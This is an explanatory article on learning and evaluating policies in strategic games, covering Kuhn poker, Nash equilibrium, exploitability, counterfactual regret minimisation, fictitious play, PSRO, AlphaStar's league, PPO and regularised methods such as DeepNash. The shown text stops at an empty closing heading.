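# Learning policies in complex strategic games, and judging whether they are safe to deploy

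## Games, policies and what it means to play well

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes also depend on what other people decide. A game has players, a set of actions open to each of them, and a pay-off for each at the end, so an auction is a game just as chess is. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action for everything a player may have observed. Reinforcement learning finds policies by trial and error. A program plays, receives a reward, and shifts its probabilities towards the actions that went better than expected. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists Go, chess, poker and video games among the areas where programs that practise against themselves have developed strategies beyond human expertise.

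Judging whether such a policy plays *well* is harder than a win over a champion suggests, and most of the difficulty already appears in a game with three cards.

### Poker with three cards

Go is a game of perfect information because the players move in turn and both see the whole board. Poker has imperfect information because each player holds cards that the other cannot see. Rock-paper-scissors also has imperfect information, since the players move at the same time and neither knows the other's choice.

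Real poker is far too large to work through by hand. *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (Kuhn, 1950) reduces it to a game that fits on a page and still includes bluffing. Two players each put in one unit and draw one card from a pack of three (low, middle and high). The player who acts first, the opener, may pass or bet one more unit. The other player, the responder, then has the same choice. Two passes in a row or two bets in a row end the hand, and the higher card wins the money. Passing after a bet means folding, which costs the player the unit already put in, and betting after a bet means calling. If the opener passes and the responder bets, the opener gets a second turn to fold or call.

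In Kuhn's game, an opener who holds the middle card, has passed, and now faces a bet can't tell whether the responder has the low card or the high one. These are two different true states of the game, but the opener has to act the same way in both. An information state is all that one player has seen and done so far, and it covers every true state consistent with it. Each player has six information states, one for each combination of three cards and two betting situations. A policy assigns probabilities to actions at information states rather than true states, because a player can't use the hidden card to choose an action.

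A policy assigns probabilities to actions, rather than simply naming the best one, because a fixed choice can fail once the other player adjusts to it. Suppose the opener always passes first and the responder always bets with the high card. If the responder never bluffs with the low card, a bet always means the high card, so an opener with the middle card folds every time. Bluffing would then be better, since passing with the low card loses 1 for certain, while betting wins 1 against the middle card and loses 2 against the high card, an average loss of 1/2. If the responder always bluffs, the opener calls with the middle card every time, and each bluff loses 2 where a pass would have lost 1.

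In Kuhn's solution, the responder bluffs with the low card one time in three. When the opener holds the middle card, a quarter of the responder's bets are therefore bluffs. Calling wins 2 against a bluff and loses 2 otherwise, for an average loss of 1. Folding also loses 1, so the opener does equally well either way. By similar reasoning, the opener calls with the middle card one time in three, which leaves the responder indifferent about bluffing.

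### Best responses, equilibrium and the value of a game

The expected return, J(π₁, π₂), is the opener's average pay-off over all deals and all random choices when the opener uses policy π₁ and the responder uses π₂. Kuhn's game is zero-sum, meaning the two pay-offs always add up to zero, so the responder's average is −J. Here is the calculation for an opener who always passes first, with both players then using the probabilities above.

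| Opener's card | Responder's card | What happens | Opener's average pay-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | middle | both pass | −1 |
| low | high | responder bets, opener folds | −1 |
| middle | low | responder bluffs 1/3 of the time, opener calls 1/3 of bluffs | +2/3 |
| middle | high | responder bets, opener calls 1/3 of the time | −4/3 |
| high | low | responder bluffs 1/3 of the time, opener always calls | +4/3 |
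| high | middle | both pass | +1 |

The six deals are equally likely and the last column adds up to −1/3, so the player who acts first loses an average of 1/18 of a unit per hand.

A best response is the policy that earns the most against the other players' fixed policies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by deviating alone. Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every finite game has at least one such equilibrium if players may randomise.

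With two players and a zero-sum game, an equilibrium also carries a guarantee. The most that the opener can secure against the worst possible responder equals the least to which the responder can hold the best possible opener:

max over π₁ of min over π₂ of J(π₁, π₂) = min over π₂ of max over π₁ of J(π₁, π₂) = v

The number v is the value of the game, −1/18 in Kuhn's case. An opener with an equilibrium policy loses no more than that on average against anybody, including a responder who knows the policy by heart. If the players swap seats after every hand, the guarantee becomes "at worst, break even". (With three players it fails, because the other two can move in ways that hurt the third.)

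The opener has a whole family of equilibrium policies. Kuhn found that the opener may bet the high card with any probability γ, as long as it bets the low card with probability γ/3 and calls on the middle card with probability γ/3 + 1/3. The responder has only one equilibrium policy. The opener's choice within the family doesn't affect its guarantee because, as Nash notes, equilibrium policies in two-player zero-sum games are interchangeable, meaning that any equilibrium policy for one seat forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium policy for the other. A developer can therefore train a policy in private, without knowing which equilibrium the opponent has chosen, and lose nothing by it.

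In this solution, the responder must also call an opening bet with the middle card one time in three, even against an opener who never makes such a bet. A responder who always folded there would let the opener profit by bluffing. So a policy must respond well even in situations that good play never reaches, where a learning program gets the least practice.

### Exploitability

Most policies are not equilibrium policies, and exploitability measures by how much they fall short. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define it for a pair of policies π = (π₁, π₂), one for each seat:

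expl(π) = [max over π₁′ of J(π₁′, π₂) − min over π₂′ of J(π₁, π₂′)] / 2

The first term is what a best-responding opener earns against π₂, and the second is what π₁ earns against a best-responding responder. Half their difference is the average winnings of a worst-case opponent who plays half the games in each seat. π₂'s shortfall is J(π₁′, π₂) − v and π₁'s is v − J(π₁, π₂′), where v is the value of the game. Adding them cancels v, so measuring a policy's exploitability does not require solving the game.

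Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and both players choose rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best response to this policy is paper, which beats rock half the time and loses to scissors a quarter of the time, so it earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Rock earns 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, and scissors earns 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. The first term of the formula is therefore 0.25 and the second, by symmetry, is −0.25, so the exploitability is (0.25 + 0.25)/2 = 0.25. Exploitability is 0 if both players choose each move a third of the time, and 1, the worst possible, if both always play rock.

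For a less artificial example, suppose the responder in the three-card game plays Kuhn's solution but never bluffs with the low card. The opener's best response is to bet the high card and fold the middle card to any bet. The opener then earns 1/18 per hand, instead of losing 1/18 as it would if both players played the equilibrium. If this responder is paired with an equilibrium opener, the pair's exploitability is 1/18.

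These calculations are easy because the game is tiny. Computing an exact best response requires a pass through the whole tree of possible play. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, estimate that two-player limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁴ decision points, which makes the computation barely feasible. The no-limit version has about 10¹⁶⁰, far too many for an exact computation. For games of that size, researchers train or search for an approximate best response, whose winnings give only a lower bound on what an exact best response would win.

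### Beating many opponents and being hard to beat

Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. A game with such a cycle is intransitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, you still can't infer who wins between A and C. Suppose a player who always chooses rock faces ten opponents, of whom eight always choose scissors, one always chooses rock, and one always chooses paper. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, the rock player averages 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 per round and ranks at the top. The equilibrium player, who chooses each move with equal probability, averages 0. But anyone who notices the rock player's habit can beat it every round by choosing paper, which no one can do to the equilibrium player.

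The average therefore depends as much on the field as on the player. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a lopsided variant of rock-paper-scissors in which both sides lose if they match. When all opponents counted equally, rock ranked first and the equilibrium strategy third of four. When most of the field played something close to paper, scissors ranked first, and an evaluator could have put rock, paper or scissors first by choosing the field.

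This also happens outside toy games. *VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2025) trained agents by several methods to play competitive Pokémon battles, a two-player game with hidden information and simultaneous moves. With one fixed team, an agent that learned against its own past versions beat the top-rated agent 83 games to 17. The top-rated agent beat a third by the same score, and the third beat the first 62 to 38. The top-rated agent also won matches against a human expert who had qualified for the world championships. Yet an opponent trained specifically to beat it was winning about 100% of the time after 3 million training steps, a weakness that neither its rating nor its wins against the expert had revealed.

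Head-to-head results understate weakness even when there is no cycle. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent with a standard method on default settings, then tested it against a near-equilibrium policy at Leduc poker, a small game with a six-card pack. The agent lost 0.72 units a game. A best response would have won 2.39 a game from it (4.78 summed over the two seats), slightly more than from an agent that acts at random. The near-equilibrium policy won less than a third of that because it guards against losses rather than exploiting its opponent's mistakes. This is why *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) reports exploitability alongside results against fixed opponents, since brittle agents can score well against those opponents just by exploiting their quirks.

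Low exploitability isn't a complete measure of good play either. An equilibrium policy does not specifically target an opponent's mistakes, as Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) set out to show in *AlphaExploitem*. They gave a poker agent a memory of earlier hands against the same opponent and trained it partly against deliberately flawed players. In Kuhn's game, it won about 0.38 big blinds (the standard betting unit) per hand from those players, compared with about 0.03 for a similar agent without the memory or the training against flawed players. Against unfamiliar weak players, the gain was much harder to see in the raw winnings in Kuhn's game, but it carried over in Leduc poker. Exploitability is also a blunt measure when a single flaw loses the whole game. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one losing line and a program that always resigns are both maximally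 exploitable. The strong program is better because its flaw is harder to find, which exploitability doesn't measure.

### Networks and self-play

Twelve information states fit in a table, but larger games need a function that can generalise to positions outside its training data. Current systems use a neural network for this. A policy network takes an encoding of the information state and returns a probability for each action. A value network takes the same input and predicts the final pay-off. Because the input leaves out the hidden cards, the value network learns an average over the true states that the player cannot tell apart. Often the two are a single network with two outputs. The training games come from self-play, in which the agent plays against current or past copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. In the simplest form of self-play, the agent only learns to beat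 its latest copy, and its policy can cycle. An agent that leans towards rock learns paper, then scissors to beat its own paper, then rock again. Rudolph and colleagues note that such cycling can end in a maximally exploitable policy, and much of the research on learning in these games has aimed to prevent it.

### Four questions before deployment

Someone deciding whether to deploy a learned policy has to assess how well it plays on average, how badly it can do against an opponent, how it behaves with partners, and how it affects people outside the game. Each question requires different evidence, and we can infer little about the others from a good result on one.

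A policy's average strength depends on its opponents. A tournament can measure it as long as the entrants resemble the people the policy will meet in use. Exploitability measures the worst case, which matters most where opponents can study the policy at length and face it again. The two measures can differ widely, as they do for the Pokémon agent. Average strength might be enough for a game app, but it clearly isn't for network security or aerial combat, which Rudolph and colleagues list among the applications of these algorithms.

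Playing with partners raises a different problem, which one of Nash's examples shows. Two players each choose between two options. If they match, each earns 1; if they don't, each loses 10. Matching on either option is an equilibrium. An agent that has always practised with a partner who picks the first option plays perfectly with that partner, and an agent from another training run that settled on the second option does equally well with its own. When these two agents are paired, each loses 10 every round. Equilibrium strategies are not interchangeable here, as they are in zero-sum games, so training in private is no longer safe. Exploitability does not measure this failure because it assumes an opponent with opposite interests.

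J counts only the players' pay-offs, so none of the formulas above include effects on people outside the game. Rudolph and colleagues also list autonomous vehicles as an application. A driving policy could have zero exploitability against the other cars in its simulator and still be dangerous to cyclists if whoever wrote the reward left them out.

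## Learning from regret and from past opponents

When self-play cycles, averaging the agent's past policies does not always produce an equilibrium. It works in rock, paper, scissors because the agent plays each move a third of the time over a full cycle, which happens to be the equilibrium. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) gives a small game where averaging fails. Two players each choose A or B, and the table shows what the row player wins from the column player.

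| | Column chooses A | Column chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Row chooses A | 1 | −2 |
| Row chooses B | −2 | 4 |

In equilibrium, both players choose A two times in three and the game is worth 0. If they instead take turns switching to a best response to the other's latest choice, they go around in a cycle. When the row player chooses A, the column player switches to B, the row player switches to B, the column player switches back to A, and the row player does the same. Over a full cycle, both choose A half the time. But a column player who always chooses A wins 0.5 a round from a row player who mixes evenly, and a row player who always chooses B wins 1 a round from a column player who mixes evenly. The exploitability of the pair of average strategies is therefore (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75.

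Cycling can happen even when good play needs no randomness. Schmid adds a fourth move to rock-paper-scissors, water, which ties with everything. Two players who always choose water are in equilibrium, but a sequence of best responses can cycle through the other three moves forever.

So a learner has to make better use of its past. It can keep a running total of the gains it missed by not choosing other actions, or save its old policies and train against a well-chosen mixture of them.

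### Regret matching

Regret is how much more a player would have earned with the best fixed choice in hindsight. Regret matching keeps a running total of regret for each action and picks actions in proportion to the positive totals. Neller and Lanctot (2013) work through two rounds of it in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*.

You play rock, your opponent plays paper, and you lose 1. Paper would have earned 0 and scissors 1. Subtracting the −1 you got from each action's payoff gives regrets of 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. Dividing these by their sum, 3, gives your next policy, (0, 1/3, 2/3). Suppose you then draw scissors and your opponent plays rock. You lose 1 again, and this round's regrets are 1, 2 and 0. The totals are now 1, 3 and 2, so the next policy is (1/6, 1/2, 1/3). If no action has a positive total, you choose uniformly at random.

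In self-play, the program knows the opponent's whole policy, so it can use each action's expected pay-off instead of the result of a single round. According to Schmid, if pay-offs are between 0 and 1, the total regret over T rounds with n actions is at most √(nT), whatever the opponent does. The average regret per round is then at most √(n/T), or about 0.017 for three actions and 10,000 rounds. A rule that always picks the action with the most regret has no such guarantee, because an opponent who can predict the choice can punish it every time.

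### Why the average policy approaches equilibrium

Suppose both players learn this way for T rounds, updating at the same time. Let u be player 1's average pay-off, let r₁ and r₂ be the two players' average regrets per round, and let π̄₁ and π̄₂ be the averages of the policies they used. Meeting each of player 2's T policies once gives the same total, for a fixed choice, as meeting their average T times. Player 1's best fixed choice in hindsight is therefore a best response to π̄₂, and the same goes for player 2 and π̄₁:

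max over π₁′ of J(π₁′, π̄₂) = u + r₁

min over π₂′ of J(π̄₁, π₂′) = u − r₂

Exploitability is half the difference between these two lines, and u cancels:

expl(π̄₁, π̄₂) = (r₁ + r₂)/2

As both regrets shrink towards zero, so does the exploitability of the average pair.

This argument doesn't apply to the last policy. Neller and Lanctot point out that the totals fluctuate from round to round, so an action that belongs in the equilibrium mix can have a negative total at any given moment, and therefore a probability of zero. They describe confusion about this point as the most common misunderstanding of the whole family of methods. A developer who stops training and releases the final policy has released something the theorem doesn't cover.

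### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Plain regret matching keeps a regret total for every complete plan, which is impractical in games with several moves. In Kuhn's three-card poker, each player has six information states with two actions at each, which makes 2⁶ = 64 complete plans. Ten more such states would make 65,536. In 2007, Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues showed in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* how to keep a total for each action at each information state instead, so a player in Kuhn's game needs only twelve. They called the method counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR).

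At an information state I, one round's regret for action a is

r(I, a) = Σ p(h) × [value of a at h − value of the current policy at h]

The sum runs over the true states h that the player can't tell apart. The weight p(h) is the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices lead to h, with the player's own earlier actions counted as certain. The weight is counterfactual because it is computed as if the player had tried to reach h. If it included the player's own probabilities, a state that the current policy avoids would get no updates, and the player could never learn that going there had become worthwhile.

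In this example, both players start by choosing at random, which has an exploitability of about 0.46 in this game, as Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo (2026) report in *BluffJAX*, a collection of fast game simulators. The opener has the middle card, has passed and now faces a bet. The probability that the opener is dealt the middle card and the responder the low card is 1/6, and the responder bets half the time, so this true state has weight 1/12. The true state where the responder has the high card has the same weight. Calling wins 2 against the low card and loses 2 against the high card, for a weighted total of 0. Folding loses 1 in both states, for a weighted total of −1/6. The current policy calls half the time and folds half the time, so it gets −1/12. The regret is therefore +1/12 for calling and −1/12 for folding, and in the next round the opener always calls here.

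For a responder who holds the low card after a pass, the same calculation gives +1/24 for bluffing and −1/24 for passing, so this responder always bluffs in the next round. Always bluffing does badly against someone who always calls, and the regrets eventually make the responder bluff less. The current policies keep overshooting in this way while the responder's average bluffing rate approaches the equilibrium value of one in three.

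Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at that player's information states. CFR can therefore reduce overall regret by running regret matching separately at each information state. Each iteration passes through the game tree once, carrying the probabilities of reaching each state down and the payoffs back up, and then updates the regret totals.

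When CFR averages a player's policies across rounds, it weights each round's policy at an information state by the probability that the player's own actions lead there. Suppose that in one round the opener always passes with the middle card and would call a bet a third of the time. In the next round it always bets that card, but would call every time if it passed. A simple average of the calling rates is 2/3. But the opener never has to decide whether to call in the second round, so the correct average policy calls a third of the time.

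Zinkevich and colleagues tried the method on two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has nearly 10¹⁸ game states. They grouped similar hands to get a smaller game with about 1.65 × 10¹² states, and ran 2 billion iterations in under 14 days on four processors. The resulting policy's exploitability in the smaller game was 0.0022 small bets per hand (the small bet is the fixed stake in the early rounds), compared with 0.75 for a player who always folds. In the full game, an opponent who can distinguish the grouped hands may win much more, but the researchers couldn't compute how much.

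The guaranteed rate is slow, since average regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√T and a tenfold improvement can take a hundred times as many iterations. A 2014 variant called CFR+ often does far better. It resets negative regret totals to zero after every iteration, so an action that did badly early can return as soon as it does well. It also updates the players in turn and gives later policies more weight in the average. In 2015, a team that included its inventor used it to solve limit hold'em with a program called Cepheus. Schmid writes that nobody really knows why CFR+ is so fast, and in some known games it does no better than the original CFR.

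### Sampling and neural networks

Even one pass through the tree takes too much computation in most games. Zinkevich and colleagues sampled the cards, so each iteration visited only 18,496 states. Monte Carlo CFR goes further, and its most extreme version plays out a single game per iteration and updates only the information states that game reaches.

The program has to give rare events more weight to keep the totals right on average. Suppose a player reaches a decision only after nine earlier choices between two options, and the sampler picks each at random. A given sequence of those choices comes up once in 2⁹ = 512 games. Because CFR treats the player's own earlier actions as certain, the result has to be multiplied by 512 when the sequence comes up and counted as zero otherwise. The average is correct, but individual samples vary widely, and the bound on regret gets exponentially worse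 as games get longer.

Schmid and co-workers reduced the noise with a baseline, an estimate of each action's value. The program subtracts the estimate from the sampled result and adds back the estimate's known average, so errors in the estimate cancel out and only the difference between result and estimate varies. They found that this sped up convergence by orders of magnitude. Without such a correction, CFR+ usually loses its advantage when it uses sampling.

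In large games, the table of totals must also be replaced. Deep CFR (2019) trains one neural network to predict regrets, including at information states it has never visited, and another to reproduce the average policy. DREAM (2020) learns from single sampled games and uses a learned baseline to reduce the noise. Rudolph and colleagues argue that its weights still produce feedback that a network struggles to learn from, especially in games with many steps. ESCHER, a later method, removes the weights, but it has to collect its data with a uniformly random policy, which makes it hard to sample enough of the positions that matter. The best-known successes of CFR, the poker programs Libratus and DeepStack, combined it with search during play.

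### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, which dates from 1951, each new policy is a best response to the average of all the opponent's past policies, rather than to only the latest one, as in plain self-play.

Suppose an agent plays rock-paper-scissors by choosing the best response to the average of its past moves, starting with rock and switching moves whenever two are equally good. It plays paper second, because paper beats rock, and again third, because paper is still best when the average is half rock and half paper. Scissors then does equally well, so the agent switches. Its first twelve moves are one rock, two papers, three scissors, three rocks and three papers, for a total of four rocks, five papers and three scissors. The best response to that average wins 1/12 per round. In this example, the exploitability of the average after n rounds is 1/n, while the newest policy is always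 a single move, with the worst possible exploitability of 1.

Julia Robinson proved in the same year that the average converges to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. However, Schmid notes that the number of rounds this takes grows exponentially in bad cases.

Rudolph and colleagues explain that, in a game with several moves, playing the average means drawing one past policy at random at the start and using it until the end. Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP, 2016) avoids storing all those policies by training two networks. One uses reinforcement learning to find a best response to the opponent's average play. The other learns to imitate what the first has done throughout training, so it approximates the average policy and is the network to use afterwards. Zhang and colleagues report that NFSP was competitive at limit hold'em. Many later systems instead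 store old versions of the policy and pick one at random as the opponent for each training game.

### Double oracle and policy-space response oracles

An equal-weight average counts a clumsy early policy as much as a strong recent one. Double oracle (2003) works out the weights instead, by treating the choice among past policies as a game of its own. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO, 2017) use the same loop for large games, with neural networks as the policies and reinforcement learning to find the best responses:

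1. Give each player a small set of policies, perhaps just one random policy.
2. Play every policy in player 1's set against every policy in player 2's set, and write the average pay-offs in a table.
3. Solve the table as a one-move game. The solution is an equilibrium mix, which gives a probability for each policy in each player's set.
4. For each player, find a best response to the other player's mix. All policies are allowed here, including ones outside the table.
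5. If neither best response earns more than the current mix does, stop and return the mixes. Otherwise, add the new policies to the sets and go back to step 2.

When the best responses are exact, meeting the stopping rule proves that the mixes form an equilibrium of the whole game, because no policy in that game can improve on them. This holds even if the table contains only a tiny part of the game.

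Zhang and colleagues trace the loop in rock-paper-scissors. If both players start with only rock, the best response is paper. The equilibrium of the table with rock and paper is to play paper every time, so the next addition is scissors. Once the table holds all three moves, its equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no response beats that. The exploitability of the mix was 1 after the first and second steps and 0 after the third. The loop can thus run without producing anything safer to use, and may do so for a long time in a game with thousands of relevant policies. In the worst case, it has to add every policy in the game, even when the equilibrium uses only a few.

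PSRO also makes the stopping rule less reliable. Reinforcement learning finds only an approximate best response, so it may fail to beat the current mix of policies even when a better response exists. The loop can therefore stop well short of an equilibrium.

Mixing whole policies at the start of a game has another weakness. A player who needs to vary its behaviour independently at many decisions may need a separate policy for each combination of choices. Extensive-form double oracle (2021) allows mixing at every information state, and according to Zhang and colleagues, its number of iterations grows only linearly with the number of information states.

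### AlphaStar and its league

The largest system of this kind is AlphaStar, which DeepMind developed in 2019 for StarCraft II. In this video game, two players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time, each playing one of three species with different units. AlphaStar first learned to imitate expert human games. It then trained by reinforcement learning in a league, a growing population of agents and frozen earlier versions of them.

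Simple self-play always uses the latest policy as the opponent, fictitious play samples past policies evenly, and PSRO samples them with equilibrium probabilities. AlphaStar instead favoured opponents that the learner still struggled against. If the learner beats an opponent with probability x, one such rule gives that opponent a weight of (1 − x)². A learner that beats three past opponents 90%, 50% and 10% of the time would play about 1%, 23% and 76% of its games against them. An alternative weight, x(1 − x), favours opponents of similar strength and gives about 21%, 58% and 21%. Unlike PSRO, neither rule requires computing an equilibrium.

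The league had agents in three roles, which Zhang and colleagues describe as follows.

| Role | Opponents | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Itself and the whole pool of past players | Periodically adds a frozen copy to the pool, and never starts afresh |
| Main exploiter | Only the main agents | Adds a copy after a high win rate or a set amount of training, then starts afresh |
| League exploiter | The whole pool | Adds a copy after a high win rate, and sometimes starts afresh |

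Only the main agents had to play well in general, and the final AlphaStar policy came from them. A main exploiter needed just one strategy that the current main agents couldn't handle, even if any other opponent would have crushed it. Once its copy was in the pool, the main agents had to train against it and fix the weakness. League exploiters searched for weaknesses that the whole population shared, which a main agent might never meet by playing its own relatives. (Researchers have since tried exploiters as a defence in Go.)

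AlphaStar's wins against professional players in one-on-one matches are good evidence of its strength against people who play in roughly the ways its training covered, but they don't put an upper limit on its exploitability. Zhang and colleagues note that AlphaStar's success has no formal game-theoretic proof. An agent may still have a weakness even if an exploiter fails to find one within its training budget.

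The wins also don't show that a league was necessary. OpenAI Five beat the world champion team at a simplified version of the video game Dota 2 in 2019 without training against exploiters. It played about 80% of its training games against its latest copy and the rest against past versions. Fictitious Cross-Play (2023), a later method for simulated football, used only two populations, a main one and another that trained only to beat it. The method won over 94% of its matches against an earlier football agent.

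### What these methods cost

Each iteration of fictitious play or double oracle needs a best response, and Rudolph and colleagues point out that finding one in a large game means solving an entire reinforcement-learning problem. If one training run takes a day, a hundred iterations take a hundred days unless they can run in parallel. Developers with limited compute tend to cut the runs short, which fills the population with half-trained policies. Each new policy may also have to relearn basic skills. Some later methods, such as NeuPL (2022), keep the whole population in one network and train all of it continually, so that skills carry over.

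Estimating the pay-off table takes further computation. The one that DeepMind released for AlphaStar has 888 policies on each side, which makes 393,828 different pairings, and each entry takes many games to estimate. CFR needs no best responses, but it requires either full passes through the game tree or noisy samples. In all of these methods, the guarantee applies to an average or a mixture of policies, so a developer must either store many policies or train another network to imitate the combination, which adds error.

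Reddi and colleagues still include CFR, Deep CFR and NFSP among the baselines for their 2026 simulators, though they use exact CFR only for the small poker games. It is less clear whether the added complexity of these methods is worthwhile in larger games, since Rudolph and colleagues found that methods from all three families did not outperform well-tuned policy gradients.

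## Policy gradients in self-play

A policy-gradient method trains one policy network by having it play against itself and raising the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. It needs no stored population and no second network to imitate an average policy. Researchers long regarded this approach as unsound for games with hidden information because the policy tends to cycle. But a small penalty can damp the cycling, and the developer can then release the policy from the end of training.

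### How PPO changes a policy

The usual policy gradient in this field is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), published in 2017. It trains a policy network together with a value network, called the critic. After a batch of self-play games, the program estimates the advantage A of each action taken, meaning how much better it was than the critic expected. It then adjusts the policy to maximise an objective that Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, write as

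L = average of min[ w × A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ]

Here w is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability when the games were played, and clip keeps w between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose the old policy chose an action 20% of the time, its advantage was positive, and ε is 0.2. The objective rises until the new probability reaches 24% and is flat after that, so one batch gives no incentive to raise the probability further. If the advantage was negative, lowering the probability increases the objective only down to 16%. The minimum matters when an update has moved a probability the wrong way, because moving it back then still increases the objective.

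### Why the policy goes round in circles

In a game like chess, some move is always at least as good as the others, and a policy can settle on it. But when an equilibrium requires a mixture of actions, as in Kuhn's game, every action in the mixture has the same expected payoff against an equilibrium opponent, so a player gains nothing by keeping the probabilities where they are. Once the probabilities drift, each player keeps adjusting toward a best response to the other's changing policy. Rudolph and colleagues note that the resulting dynamics generally cycle, diverge or become chaotic.

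We can follow this in rock-paper-scissors with a simple relative of PPO. Both players use the same policy, and at each step they multiply the probability of each move by exp(η × q), where q is the move's expected pay-off against the current policy and η is the step size. They then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.

If the policy is rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, q is 0 for rock, 0.25 for paper and −0.25 for scissors. With η = 1, the three products are 0.5, 0.321 and 0.195. Dividing by their sum, 1.016, gives a new policy of about (0.49, 0.32, 0.19). The probability of paper keeps growing until it is the most common move, and then scissors starts to win more often than it loses.

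The policy also spirals outwards. The product of its three probabilities is largest, at 1/27, when they are equal. Since the three values of q add up to zero, multiplying each probability by its exp(η × q) leaves this product unchanged. But rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 divides each by a sum that is greater than 1 unless the policy is uniform, so the product falls at every step. Smaller steps slow the drift but don't stop it. With small steps, the average policy still comes close to equilibrium, as it does with regret matching.

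### A pull towards a reference policy

Magnetic mirror descent (MMD), which Sokota and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy ρ, called the magnet. At each information state, the new policy is the π that maximises

E[q(A)] − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ)

Here A is an action drawn from π, and πₜ is the current policy. KL(π, ρ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over actions of π(a) × log[π(a)/ρ(a)]. It is zero when the two policies match and grows as they differ more. The first term favours high-value actions, the second pulls the policy towards the reference with strength α, and the third limits the step size.

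Setting the derivative to zero makes (1 + αη) log π equal to log πₜ + ηq + αη log ρ, plus a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The solution is therefore

πₜ₊₁ ∝ [πₜ × exp(ηq) × ρ^(αη)]^(1/(1 + αη))

If α is zero, this is the rule that spirals outwards. If α is positive and the reference is uniform, ρ contributes the same factor for every action and cancels, so the only difference from that rule is the outer exponent. This exponent is less than 1, so it evens out the probabilities a little at each step. In the table below, η is 1 and α is 0.5, which makes the exponent 2/3. Each policy lists the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors in that order.

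| Step | Policy, α = 0 | Exploitability | Policy, α = 0.5 | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.49, 0.32, 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.44, 0.33, 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.43, 0.42, 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.38, 0.38, 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.32, 0.53, 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.33, 0.40, 0.27 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.21, 0.61, 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.31, 0.39, 0.30 | 0.08 |

With the penalty, the policy still turns, and its exploitability doesn't fall at every single step, but each turn is tighter than the last.

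### Why the penalty has to shrink

Rock-paper-scissors is a lucky case because its equilibrium is uniform, so a pull towards the uniform policy is a pull in the right direction. In general, the update stops changing the policy when

π ∝ ρ × exp(q/α)

At this point, better actions are more likely, but worse ones still have some probability. Game theorists call this point a quantal-response equilibrium, which usually differs from a Nash equilibrium.

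In Schmid's game with options A and B, both players choose A two times in three at equilibrium. With a uniform reference and α = 1, the row player chooses A 57% of the time and the column player 70%, and exploitability is 0.19. With α = 0.1, the figures are 66% and 67%, and exploitability falls to 0.02. So a developer who wants a policy close to equilibrium has to lower α over training.

Lowering α too early brings the cycle back. In rock-paper-scissors, small deviations die out only if α is more than about a sixth of the step size η, so η has to decrease along with α. Straka and colleagues lowered both while training their agent for Generals.io, an online strategy game. The coefficient corresponding to α fell from 0.05 to about 0.006 over some 39,000 iterations.

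### DeepNash and a moving reference

Another way to remove the distortion is to keep the penalty and move the reference. DeepMind did this in 2022 with DeepNash, which Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) describe in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. Its learning method, regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD), repeats three steps:

1. Change the rewards. Each player pays a penalty of α × log[π(a)/ρ(a)] for the action it takes and receives the opponent's penalty, so the game remains zero-sum.
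2. Learn in the changed game, raising the probability of actions that do better than average, until the policy stops moving. The researchers prove that it does stop in the simple, one-move form of the method, since a measure of its distance from a single resting point keeps shrinking.
3. Make that resting point the new reference and start again.

They work through this in matching pennies, where each player shows heads or tails and the first player wins if the two match. In equilibrium, both show heads half the time. With a starting reference of 99.9% heads for both players and a penalty strength of 0.2, the first round of learning stops at 89.6% heads for the first player and 26.3% for the second. This is much closer to the original game's equilibrium than the starting reference was, but still not an equilibrium. Continuing the calculation gives about 47% and 39% after the next round, then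 48% and 50%.

Stratego was a hard test because each player secretly arranges 40 pieces before play, in any of about 10⁶⁶ ways, and a game can last hundreds of moves. DeepNash used no search. Its network always gave bad moves some probability, so the developers trained it to drop very unlikely actions and filtered out the remaining obvious mistakes during play. In April 2022, it won 42 of 50 ranked matches on Gravon, the largest online Stratego platform, and ranked third. It also won over 97% of its games against existing Stratego programs. Computing a best response in Stratego is intractable, as Perolat and colleagues acknowledge, so nobody could check how close the network was to equilibrium. Ataraxos, a Stratego agent that combines a policy gradient with search during play, has since reached a superhuman level.

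### The policy-gradient hypothesis

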